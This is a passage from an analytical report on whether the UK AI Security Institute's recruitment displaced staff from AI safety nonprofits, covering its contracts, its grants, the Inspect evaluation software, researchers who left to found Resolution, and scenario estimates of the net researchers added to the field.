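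The five groups are also so small that AISI probably could not have taken many of their staff unnoticed. By McAleese's figures, they had about 85 people in total in 2025. If a quarter of AISI's roughly 100 technical staff had come directly from these groups, the groups would have lost about 25 people, equal to nearly 30% of that total. Many people in the field know each other, so somebody would probably have written about a loss that large, but a loss of five or ten people could easily have gone unnoticed.

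Nonprofits also hire from one another. Ryan Greenblatt was Redwood's chief scientist in 2024, and METR now lists him among its technical staff. His move may have been a bigger loss for Redwood than any of the others, but it didn't change the number of people working at nonprofits.

Other people leave to work alone. One researcher left METR in 2023, when it was still ARC Evals, to study the inner workings of neural networks, and returned in August 2024. They later wrote that leaving had been a mistake and that, in hindsight, their alternatives to METR should have included policy work through the government institutes. Experienced evaluators seem to have seen government as a serious option, though this one didn't take it.

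### Whether money or people ran short

At least one of the nonprofits, Apollo, was short of money when it launched in 2023 with eight researchers and engineers. It estimated that it needed another $1.4 million for its first year. By spring 2024 it had philanthropic money from seven sources and two commercial contracts, and aimed to keep at least six months' spending in reserve.

Other groups raised more than they spent in 2024. METR raised $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million, leaving enough for about eight more months at the same rate. FAR.AI took in $24.3 million, nearly three times what it spent. These surpluses would be consistent with money arriving faster than the groups could hire. But American nonprofits often have to record all of a multi-year grant in the year a donor promises it, so a large surplus may already be meant for later work. Donors had also restricted about two-thirds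 of FAR.AI's net assets.

By 2026 Barnes was saying that the main constraint was a shortage of suitable people. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of her interview with Business Insider, puts METR's staff at 35 and its top advertised salary at $503,000. Barnes said that METR would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money, but couldn't find enough people to hire. She described the shortage as affecting the whole field and, at least in that account, did not blame government recruitment.

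METR gave its donors a more cheerful account that summer in its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June. It thanked candidates for their "strong interest" and reported hiring researchers from leading PhD programmes, the founder of another nonprofit and a chief operating officer. It also reported giving full-time jobs to some of its best contractors.

The two accounts are compatible, though they were meant for different audiences. METR may have many applicants and still reject nearly all of them for senior research jobs, which would fit Kidd's account of hiring across the field.

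Barnes told Business Insider that there was far more work than METR could do, and governments, companies and even religious groups had asked it for help with testing AI. METR could therefore be short of evaluators even if it had never lost a candidate to AISI.

The shift makes departing researchers harder to replace. In 2023, the salary freed by a departure could have helped a group in Apollo's position hire someone else, but METR in 2026 already has money for people it can't find. Losing a researcher would therefore probably hurt a nonprofit more now than during AISI's first hiring wave, even though the nonprofits are larger and richer.

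### How a growing nonprofit could still have lost out

A nonprofit can grow every year and still be smaller than it would have been without AISI. For example, if METR would have reached 40 people by August 2026 had no government been hiring, its actual headcount of 35 was five short. Such a shortfall is plausible because Barnes wanted a team many times larger. But hiring by the labs, METR's own hiring standards and the small number of experienced evaluators could each have caused it without AISI.

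Growth can also hide a loss of experience. If an evaluator with five years' experience leaves METR and two people with new doctorates arrive, the headcount goes up by one. The newcomers may be excellent researchers. Apollo Research found in 2024 that new staff could usually contribute to its main projects within a week or two, but deciding which tests to build or leading the team that builds them is harder. Redwood's losses to Anthropic included some of its best-paid researchers, whom a graph of staff numbers would count the same as any other employee.

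Apollo Research became a company in January 2026. In May it had three people in its new San Francisco office and wanted at least ten by the end of the year. Investors' money now pays for some of its growth, so that growth is weak evidence of whether a nonprofit could have hired the same people.

Recruitment records would be better evidence than headcounts. A nonprofit could report how many candidates turned down its offers each year, which employers they chose instead, and how long its senior jobs stayed open. METR already tracks whether its recruits worked in AI safety before, so it may also know how many of the people it wanted went to AISI.

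## Grants, tools and staff that went from government to nonprofits

Money, software and staff have also gone from AISI to nonprofits. Its published contracts with them are worth at least £3.7 million, anyone can use its evaluation software for free, and in 2026 at least five of its staff left to build a new alignment nonprofit. But no published contract seems to name METR, Redwood or the Center for AI Safety, and the people who publicly left AISI for nonprofits seem to have gone to other organizations.

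### Payments to the early partners

By October 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce had 11 partner organisations. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, listed them when it joined. Seven were nonprofits at the time: ARC Evals (now METR), Apollo, Redwood, the Center for AI Safety, the Collective Intelligence Project, the research institute RAND and OpenMined. The other four were companies. By February 2024, Hogarth counted more than 20 partners.

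A "partnership" could involve very different amounts of work. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce said it would work closely with ARC Evals before the Bletchley summit to assess risks "just beyond the frontier", but promised only to engage with Redwood. The government doesn't seem to have published contract values for ARC Evals, Redwood or the Center for AI Safety. Some of the help may have been unpaid, since a few meetings with officials wouldn't need a contract.

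Apollo probably received government money indirectly. When Apollo Research launched in 2023, it described itself as a project of Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that acted as its fiscal sponsor. A sponsor normally signs contracts for the projects it hosts. In January 2024 the science department (DSIT) hired Rethink Priorities to create sets of tasks for testing AI systems. DSIT (2024) first valued the contract at £155,012 and later raised it to £232,518. It held no competition. According to *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’) to use in the evaluation* (DSIT, 2024), only Rethink Priorities could supply the service, for technical reasons. Apollo specialised in such tests, was already a partner of the taskforce, and had two commercial contracts by that spring. It therefore probably did the work, though neither contract notice names it.

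The contract lasted less than 12 weeks, from 8 January to 29 March 2024. Apollo could hardly have recruited and trained an evaluator in that time, so the money must have paid mostly for people it already employed. The money may still have helped with later hiring. Apollo had been short of money the year before, and £232,518 would cover one or two salaries for a year at the rates it later advertised.

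Other early partners received contracts of a similar size. According to DSIT (2024), the department bought biology tests from FutureHouse, a nonprofit in San Francisco, and cybersecurity tests from Pattern Labs, a company. It also bought research from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, according to DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024). Find a Tender, the government's procurement website, also has separate notices for Faculty, a British AI company, and Trail of Bits, a security company.

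| Supplier | Type | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | Nonprofit | £232,518 | DSIT |
| FutureHouse | Nonprofit | £235,084 | DSIT |
| Faculty | Company | £487,325 | Find a Tender |
| Trail of Bits | Company | £406,100 | Find a Tender |
| Pattern Labs | Company | £293,151 | DSIT |
| Gryphon Scientific | Company | £267,618 | DSIT |

Most of the early partners were nonprofits, but most of the £1.9 million in the table went to companies. Nonprofits received about £468,000, or 24%. That share could be slightly lower, because DSIT (2023) records £164,700 for four weeks of work by Trail of Bits, which the larger figure for that company may not include.

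### Larger contracts from 2024

In July 2025 the UK arm of Rethink Priorities won a contract against 17 other bidders to research and test what AI models can do in cyberattacks and when acting on their own. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total value of £5 million. Even the lower figure is more than ten times the 2024 contract and would pay 12 to 25 evaluators for a year at Apollo's salaries, before overheads and computing, so a nonprofit could reasonably hire new people to do the work. The notice doesn't specify whether Rethink Priorities planned to use its own staff, a project it hosts or another organisation.

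The government also paid Mila, a nonprofit AI institute in Montreal, £720,000 to deliver the 2025–26 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence for governments. The work would take about ten months, according to Find Tender's *International Resource*. With the two early contracts and the one from July 2025, this brings the published total for nonprofits to between £3.7 million and £6.2 million. The higher figure, spread over more than two years, is less than 10% of AISI's budget for one year.

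Some nonprofits may have received money that these contracts don't show. From October 2024 to March 2025, AISI paid a contractor to run a fund for buying evaluations from outside groups, because it wanted to "massively increase" the number it could use. Contracts Finder (2025) lists the contract at £2.3 million. It is unclear how much of this went to the people who built the evaluations, or how many of them worked at nonprofits.

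AISI has also run smaller grant programmes. It announced 20 recipients of its Systemic Safety Grants in April 2025. The UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* describes a fund that offered researchers anywhere in the world up to £200,000 each for work on preventing misuse, protecting critical industries and keeping AI systems under human control.

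### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s largest grant programme is the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on keeping advanced AI systems under control. AISI has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects. Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients can also get computing time, advice from a researcher on AISI's Alignment Team and, for commercial ideas, investment from private funders.

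Some of this money comes from outside the British government. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists Canada's institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropic funders among its backers. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI promised another $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), equal to a fifth of the £27 million. When a frontier lab's money reaches a nonprofit through AISI, the government organises the grant but does not fund it.

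AISI doesn't seem to have published how much of the £27 million went to nonprofits. Universities may have received a large share. The programme advertises computing "beyond typical academic reach" and invites researchers from fields ranging from computer science to cognitive science. A university grant doesn't replace an evaluator who left METR, but it may bring someone new into AI safety.

If a researcher costs £150,000 a year with overheads, the £27 million would pay for 180 years of work, or 90 people for two years, which is nearly as many people as AISI's own technical staff. This estimate assumes none of the money goes to computing or equipment, and it doesn't account for what the researchers would otherwise have done. A grant that leads a cognitive scientist to switch to alignment adds someone to the field, but a researcher who already worked on alignment may just have changed funders.

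The timing also made government funding less useful to evaluation nonprofits. In 2023, when Apollo was short of money, the published contracts were worth a few hundred thousand pounds each. The multimillion-pound programmes came later, and by 2026 METR was short of suitable people rather than money.

### Inspect, AISI's free testing software

In May 2024 the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* announced that the institute had open-sourced Inspect, the platform it uses to run evaluations. Anyone can use and change open-source software for free, so a nonprofit can benefit from the work of the institute's engineers without hiring them or telling the institute that it uses Inspect.

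A tester using Inspect supplies a set of tasks, a method for the model to attempt them, and a rule for scoring the results. For example, to test whether a model can find a password hidden on a computer, the tester writes the instructions and decides which tools the model may use, such as a command line. Inspect then sends the task to the model, runs its commands in a sealed-off environment where they can't damage a real machine, checks whether it found the password, and records every step. The tester can run the same task on another company's model by changing a setting.

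Without a program like Inspect, a group has to write its own code to connect to each model, isolate it, recover from crashes and store the results. It then has to update that code as the companies change their systems. METR built its own platform, Vivaria, before moving to Inspect, and Apollo adopted Inspect in 2024. A shared format also makes it easier for groups to run each other's tests, and lets AISI use outside evaluations without rebuilding them.

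Nobody seems to have measured how much time Inspect saves. If it saved Apollo the work of one full-time engineer in spring 2024, that would have been about 7% of its 15 staff. For a group of five, the same saving would be 20%. The smallest groups therefore have the most to gain, unless they run so few tests that simple code would be enough.

Experienced evaluators are most needed to design good tests and explain odd results, and Inspect does neither. If a nonprofit lost one of them to AISI, the software would replace little of that person's judgement. But the nonprofit's other engineers could spend less time maintaining tools, so the group might produce as much as before with fewer people, a benefit that staff counts wouldn't show.

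### The researchers who left to found Resolution

In 2026 Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, announced that he would leave for family reasons, move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a nonprofit there. It launched in June as Sequent and is now called Resolution. Its researchers want stronger grounds for confidence that a superintelligent AI would behave as intended, before anyone trains one. They plan to combine mathematical theory with experiments and to automate as much of the research as they can.

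According to Resolution's founding announcement, Irving, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau came from AISI, and Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland, Stan van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi came from the nonprofit Timaeus. An unspecified number of "more researchers" from AISI's Alignment Team were also joining. That means at least two more, so AISI lost at least five people.

Five people would be about 5% of AISI's technical staff but probably a much larger share of its Alignment Team. Neither organisation seems to have published how large that team was before or after the departures. The team may have continued in some form, because AISI's web page about the Alignment Project, which describes the 2025 grants in the past tense, still offers applicants the team's support. But AISI could have written that page before June.

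Irving's departure also affected other teams. In *Reflections on AISI* he wrote that by the end he spent about 20% of his time on alignment and 80% advising most of the institute's research teams and working on wider questions. He planned to remain an adviser to AISI.

Nonprofits as a group gained fewer staff than Resolution's staff list suggests, because the researchers from Timaeus already worked at a nonprofit. Those from AISI are a gain, but Resolution does alignment research and doesn't sell or publish routine tests of new models as METR does. An evaluation nonprofit that had lost staff to AISI would therefore not get them back through Resolution's hiring.

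Irving moved from Google DeepMind, a frontier lab, to AISI and then to a nonprofit. Resolution's founders describe joining a lab as the "natural alternative" to starting their own organisation. They chose independence partly so that they could warn people loudly if alignment turned out to be very hard, and partly because they think the labs' safety teams have settled on too few approaches. If some of them would otherwise have joined a lab, the move to nonprofits left labs as well as AISI with fewer staff.

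### Resolution's money and its effect on other employers

Weeks after the launch, Resolution received $160 million from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". At $1.35 to the pound, the grant is worth about £119 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's grants combined.

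According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Resolution gets a base of $108 million, and another $52 million depends on how well it hires and how much computing it needs, so it has a financial reason to recruit quickly. It says it pays well above the norm at nonprofits and universities, though it won't match the equity that frontier labs offer.

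Resolution aims to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. METR, Apollo, Redwood, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety together had about 85 people in 2025. A new employer about half that size or larger, with a big office in Berkeley and higher pay than AISI's, could attract more of their senior researchers than AISI did.

In their announcement, the founders wrote that a shortage of experienced researchers to lead new groups already limits what funders can do with their money, and that "we may contribute to this shortage". They also don't plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, and accept that this may reduce opportunities for early-career researchers.

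Those two effects can make each other worse. If Resolution hires a senior researcher from Redwood, Redwood loses someone who could have trained a replacement. Resolution could make up for this by training newcomers itself, but under its current plan other organisations have to do that.

Resolution has suggested some remedies. It has set aside a small part of its grant to fund other groups and intends to encourage donors to support smaller organisations. It has also asked for ideas on creating posts for younger researchers with their own projects. It plans to publish most of its work quickly and to share its automation tools where security allows. These steps could help a small group that needs money or software, but they won't give it another senior researcher.

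Resolution may also bring in people from outside AI safety. It wants to hire mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, many of whom have never worked on AI safety, and Murfet gave up a tenured job in pure mathematics to join Timaeus. If Resolution hires mostly from university mathematics departments, the field could grow without losing many staff from other safety groups. When it announced the grant, Resolution had not published figures on where its later recruits had previously worked.

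### Whether AISI trained people for nonprofits

AISI may have trained these people before they took their skills to nonprofits, or the nonprofits may now be hiring away people AISI needs. Which explanation is right depends on what each person could already do when they joined AISI.

| Person | Work at AISI | Where they went |
|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Helped plan the early research | Back to academia and advocacy, by February 2024 |
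| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist | Resolution |
| Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau | Alignment Team | Resolution |
| Tom Reed | Mostly testing models before release | GovAI, then 80,000 Hours |
| Brigit Goebelbecker | Strategy principal | Cooperative AI Foundation, as chief executive |

Krueger and Irving were established researchers before they joined AISI, so it can't take credit for training them. Irving had already led safety teams at two frontier labs, and Krueger's six months at AISI were more like a secondment from Cambridge.

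Goebelbecker is a better example of someone who may have entered the field through government. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research into how AI systems can cooperate with people and each other, announced in September that she would become its first chief executive in October (CAIF, 2026). She had spent two years working with AISI's leaders on strategy while the institute grew quickly. Her earlier jobs included work on road safety in East Africa and a cybersecurity programme in New York. Nothing in the foundation's account of her career suggests that she worked on AI safety before AISI, so the institute probably brought her into the field and a nonprofit then benefited. However, she manages organisations, and a nonprofit short of evaluators would not have hired her to test models.

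Reed tested models at AISI, which is the experience METR and Apollo look for, but he moved to GovAI, a nonprofit governance think tank, and then became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit. In his first interview as a host, he discussed alignment with Irving, his former colleague, so he still works on the subject, but he no longer evaluates models.

Of the people in the table, five left for nonprofits and one for academia. Only two named people moved from a nonprofit to AISI, both on secondment. These counts suggest that AISI has given nonprofits more people than it took, but they are biased because new nonprofits announce their founders and foundations announce their chief executives, while AISI announces few of its recruits.

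Moves to frontier labs are also hard to count because labs don't usually announce each new engineer. Several AISI researchers could have joined a lab without public notice, though Elizabeth Kelly's move from the American institute to Anthropic was public. The five known moves to nonprofits therefore don't show that most people who leave AISI go to nonprofits.

AISI seems to offer more training than Resolution plans to. Irving recommended it to people early in their careers, saying they could do advanced safety research while "being mentored by world-class research leaders". If the institute keeps hiring them on two-year contracts, some will later bring experience to nonprofits that could never have afforded to train them. But this depends on AISI keeping enough senior staff to teach them, and Resolution has just hired several people from AISI's Alignment Team, including at least one research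 leader.

Irving was leaving London for family reasons, and the jobs available to him in the Bay Area included work at AI companies as well as nonprofits, so Resolution's appeal does not fully explain his departure from AISI. His colleagues may have had different reasons. Resolution allows some staff to work remotely from London, so a researcher could leave AISI to work there without moving.

### Stress and hiring problems in 2026

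Pressure inside AISI may also be encouraging people to leave. The Financial Times reported on 22 September 2026 that several AISI employees had taken leave or sought professional counselling because of mental health difficulties, according to a Korean newspaper article, *우리가 괴물을 만드는 건가”…'AI 위험' 부담 얼마나 크길래, 개발자 줄줄이 병가·퇴사* (이, 2026). Four people familiar with the situation described intense testing before new model releases and worry about how fast the technology was improving and spreading.

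This doesn't explain the departures for Resolution, which had launched three months earlier. Someone on leave may also return to the same job. But the Financial Times report suggests why experienced testers might prefer research to more testing. METR and Apollo also test models before release, so a move to either could mean facing similar deadlines. Resolution's researchers have more control over their timetable, although they too believe superintelligence could arrive within a few years.

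AISI doesn't seem to publish how many of its jobs are vacant or how long they take to fill. The clearest sign of difficulty hiring in 2026 is Irving's appeal for a successor, in which he asked experienced research directors to contact him or AISI's leaders and offered to persuade anyone who was interested. His successor would need to lead alignment research, advise teams working on other risks, and explain technical problems to ministers. Few people can do all three, and most of them could earn much more at a frontier lab.

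The institute may find it easier to hire for less senior jobs. Irving described a "deep bench" of talented staff and wrote that government bureaucracy had become less of an obstacle as AISI produced results. The institute's ability to keep staff will be tested further during 2027, when two-year contracts end for most of the 15 senior and highly paid staff whose appointments the science department reported in 2025. They will have to renew or leave, and Resolution expects to still be hiring then.

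## An estimate of how many researchers the institutes added

If AISI made 100 technical hires, it probably added about 60 people to AI safety and left nonprofits about five people short. Both figures depend on assumptions, and other plausible assumptions give between 40 and 91 people added.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit AISI with having "effectively funneled top technical talent" into government, but AI safety gained less than the government did.

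### The scenarios

The calculation applies the earlier formulas to 100 hires. Here p is the share of recruits who would otherwise have worked on AI safety elsewhere, q is the share who would have done that work at a nonprofit, and r is the share of the resulting gaps that newcomers fill.

All the shares in the table are assumptions. The first three rows cover a wide range, and the last row is closer to what little is known about actual recruits.

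| Scenario | p | r | q | Net addition | Loss to nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly relocation | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 40 | 30 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 75 | 10 |
| Mostly addition | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 91 | 3 |
| Closest to the known recruits | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 60 | 5 |

In the first row, 80 of the 100 recruits would have worked on safety anyway. Newcomers fill 20 of the jobs those 80 left or would have taken, and the other 60 stay empty, so the field gains a net 40 people. Forty of the 80 would have worked at nonprofits, which fill 10 of those jobs and end up 30 people short.

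In the last row, p is 0.8 because most of the British recruits with known histories, including Leung, Irving, Davies and Bloom, would probably have stayed in AI safety. Mudigonda and Beaumont are the most likely exceptions. The 2024 survey of MATS alumni also supports a high value. But 0.8 may be too high for AISI as a whole, because the known recruits include few of its software engineers, who could more easily have stayed in ordinary technology jobs.

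The value of q is lower because the only people known to have joined AISI from a nonprofit were two founders on secondment. Some losses may have gone unnoticed, so q could also be 0.2, which would double the nonprofits' loss to ten.

There is least evidence about r. Senior evaluators seem hard to replace and junior staff much easier, so 0.5 is a compromise.

The known recruits therefore don't fit any of the first three scenarios. Many would have worked on safety anyway, as in "mostly relocation", but few would have done so at a nonprofit, as in "mostly addition". In the last row, 40 places stay empty across the field, only five of them at nonprofits. Most of the rest would be at frontier labs and universities.

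With the same shares, CAISI would have added about 20 people on net, if its budget pays for 33 and all of them do safety work. Adding the two institutes' results could understate their combined effect, though. If CAISI hired someone who would otherwise have joined AISI, that person would count as already in the field in CAISI's estimate, even though they might have stayed out of AI safety if neither institute existed.

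### Which assumption matters most

For the field as a whole, p and r affect the net addition about equally in the middle scenario. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.8 with r at 0.5 lowers the net addition from 85 to 60, and raising r from 0.25 to 0.7 with p at 0.5 increases it from 62.5 to 85.

If p is as high as the known recruits suggest, r matters more. With p at 0.8, the same change in r raises the net addition from 40 to 76, because there are more vacancies to fill when more recruits would have worked on safety anyway. Finding out how often employers replaced the people they lost would therefore improve the estimate more than tracing a few more recruits.

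The nonprofits' loss depends most on q. Raising q from 0.1 to 0.4, with r at 0.5, increases the loss from 5 people to 20.

The net addition falls below half of all hires only when p × (1 − r) is greater than 0.5. In the UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), its guidance on assessing public spending, the term for a tipping point like this is a "switching value". It rules out several possibilities:

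- If half the recruits or fewer would have worked on safety anyway, the field gains at least 50 people, even if nobody fills the gaps.
- If newcomers fill at least half the gaps, the field also gains at least 50, even if every recruit would have worked on safety anyway.
- If p is 0.8, newcomers have to fill fewer than 37.5% of the gaps for the gain to fall below 50.

AISI's hiring mostly moved people around only if most recruits were already committed to safety and their places were hard to fill. The first condition is likely true. The second is plausible for senior evaluators but less so for junior staff.

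### Giving senior researchers more weight

So far, the calculation has counted an experienced research director and a recent graduate equally. Suppose instead that 10 of the 100 hires are senior and that each counts as five juniors. Suppose also that all ten would have worked on safety anyway and that nobody replaces them. For the other 90, assume that p is 0.4 and r is 0.6.

The 100 hires are now worth 140 units, 50 for the senior researchers and 90 for the juniors. The senior researchers add nothing to the field, because each brings five units to AISI and leaves a gap of five units somewhere else. The juniors add:

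90 × (1 − 0.4 × (1 − 0.6)) = 75.6

That is 54% of the 140 units. Counting everyone equally, the same hires would have a net addition of 76%.

The known recruits suggest a p of 0.8, which would lower the result. Then 80 of the 100 would have worked on safety anyway: the ten senior researchers and 70 juniors. If newcomers fill half of those juniors' places, the net addition is 55 of 140 units, or 39%. AISI could therefore have added more than half its headcount to the field but less than half its experience.

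A few senior recruits can change this result substantially. If five of the ten senior recruits in the 54% case would otherwise have left AI safety, those five add 25 units and the net addition rises to 72%. Changing the assumed plans of five junior recruits would change the net addition by less than two percentage points.

It makes sense to give founders and team leaders extra weight because they choose a group's projects, train its new staff and persuade funders to support it. A nonprofit that loses one may have to cancel work that several other people would have done. Their influence can also grow after they move. The AI Security Institute says that Jade Leung, for example, went on to be its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser. She became its vice-chair in September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*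 (2026).

The AI Security Institute's more recent hiring also includes many experienced people. At least four of the eight openings it listed in October 2026 were for a director, a team lead or a senior engineer.

Counting a senior researcher as five juniors may still be too much. AISI's top technical salary is only about 1.6 times what it pays at the grade where it expects to hire most researchers. With a weight of 1.6, the net addition in the first example would be 71%. But civil service pay scales probably understate how much more the best senior researchers achieve than juniors.

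Employers also probably fill some of the senior places. When Irving left DeepMind, the company could have promoted someone to lead his team and hired a newcomer to a junior job. If every employer that lost a senior researcher did this, the field would regain ten units, and the net addition in the first example would rise from 54% to 61%. It would rise further as the promoted researchers gained experience.

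### How this compares with official displacement rates

When British officials estimate how many jobs a public programme creates, they use "displacement" to mean the share of its results offset by losses elsewhere in the target area. If the target area is the AI safety field, displacement is p × (1 − r). It is 60% in the mostly relocation scenario, 25% in the middle one, 9% in the mostly addition one and 40% in the one closest to the known recruits.

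The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014) gave rough values for officials who had no better information, with 25% for low displacement, 50% for medium and 75% for high. On that scale, the known recruits suggest low to medium displacement. The government has since withdrawn the guide as out of date, and MHCLG, the housing ministry, now tells officials to make these assumptions case by case. In one of its worked examples, MHCLG assumes no displacement for simplicity, but adds that this is "very unlikely in practice".

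Measured rates come from the Department for Business, Innovation and Skills' *Research to improve the assessment of additionality* (2009), which collected results from more than 280 evaluations of economic development and regeneration schemes. The table applies some of its averages to 100 hires and also includes City Challenge, an English urban regeneration programme.

| Type of programme | Area considered | Displacement | Net addition from 100 hires | Source |
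|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | Part of a region | 21.5% | 78.5 | Department for Business, Innovation and Skills |
| All types | Region | 29.6% | 70.4 | Department for Business, Innovation and Skills |
| Science, research and innovation | Region | 24.5% | 75.5 | Department for Business, Innovation and Skills |
| City Challenge training and education | Programme area | 8% | 92 | Homes and Communities Agency |
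| City Challenge training and education | Whole UK | 80% | 20 | Homes and Communities Agency |

The regional averages are close to the middle scenario, but they are weak evidence for it because they measure a different kind of displacement. The Department for Business, Innovation and Skills counted only customers that supported businesses took from their competitors, whereas AISI competes with other safety groups for staff. The department noted that labour-market displacement "is rarely researched".

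The small size of the AI safety field is another reason for caution. AISI's 100 technical staff equal about 9% of the field by McAleese's count, or 2.5 to 5% by Kidd's. A scheme that creates 100 ordinary jobs in an English region would need a far smaller share of the region's workers. The Homes and Communities Agency warned that a supported business may use up scarce skilled labour or raise its price, which is the main worry about AISI. Displacement is therefore probably above the regional averages for experienced evaluators, but it could be lower for software engineers because AISI can hire them from a much larger market.

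The estimate also depends heavily on the area considered. City Challenge's training projects displaced few jobs nearby, but losses elsewhere in the country offset most of the jobs they created. Similarly, AISI's hiring may add more people to AI safety in Britain than worldwide.

The strictest official assumption is 100% displacement, meaning that whoever fills a new job leaves another one elsewhere in the economy. The UK government tells officials to assume this unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Even under this assumption, AISI could still have added people to AI safety, because an engineer who leaves a phone company for AISI adds one person to the field without adding anyone to the British workforce.

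None of these rates can replace evidence about the recruits themselves. The Homes and Communities Agency considered purpose-made surveys and modelling the best source, ahead of figures from other programmes. It considered default values inadequate when officials used them without checking that they suited the programme.

### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate assumes that people achieve as much at AISI as they would elsewhere. In the mostly-relocation scenario, AISI gains 100 researchers and other employers have 60 fewer. If access to unreleased models made each AISI researcher 20% more productive, the field would gain the work of 60 people instead of 40. If bureaucracy made them 20% less productive, it would gain the work of 20.

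The formula also ignores when people would have entered the field. Suppose an engineer joined AISI in 2024 but would have moved into AI safety in 2026 anyway. AISI's offer added two years of work, but the formula can only count the engineer as one added researcher or zero.

AISI's headcount also leaves out people who have since left. An engineer who joined from a bank and later moved to METR is still an addition to the field, but one who went back to the bank was only a temporary addition.

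The estimate covers only AISI's own staff, not the researchers it funds elsewhere. The Alignment Project's grants could pay about 90 people for two years. If a third of them were new to AI safety and would not have entered the field otherwise, the grants would add another 30 people for those two years. That is half as many as AISI's hiring adds in the scenario that best matches its known recruits.
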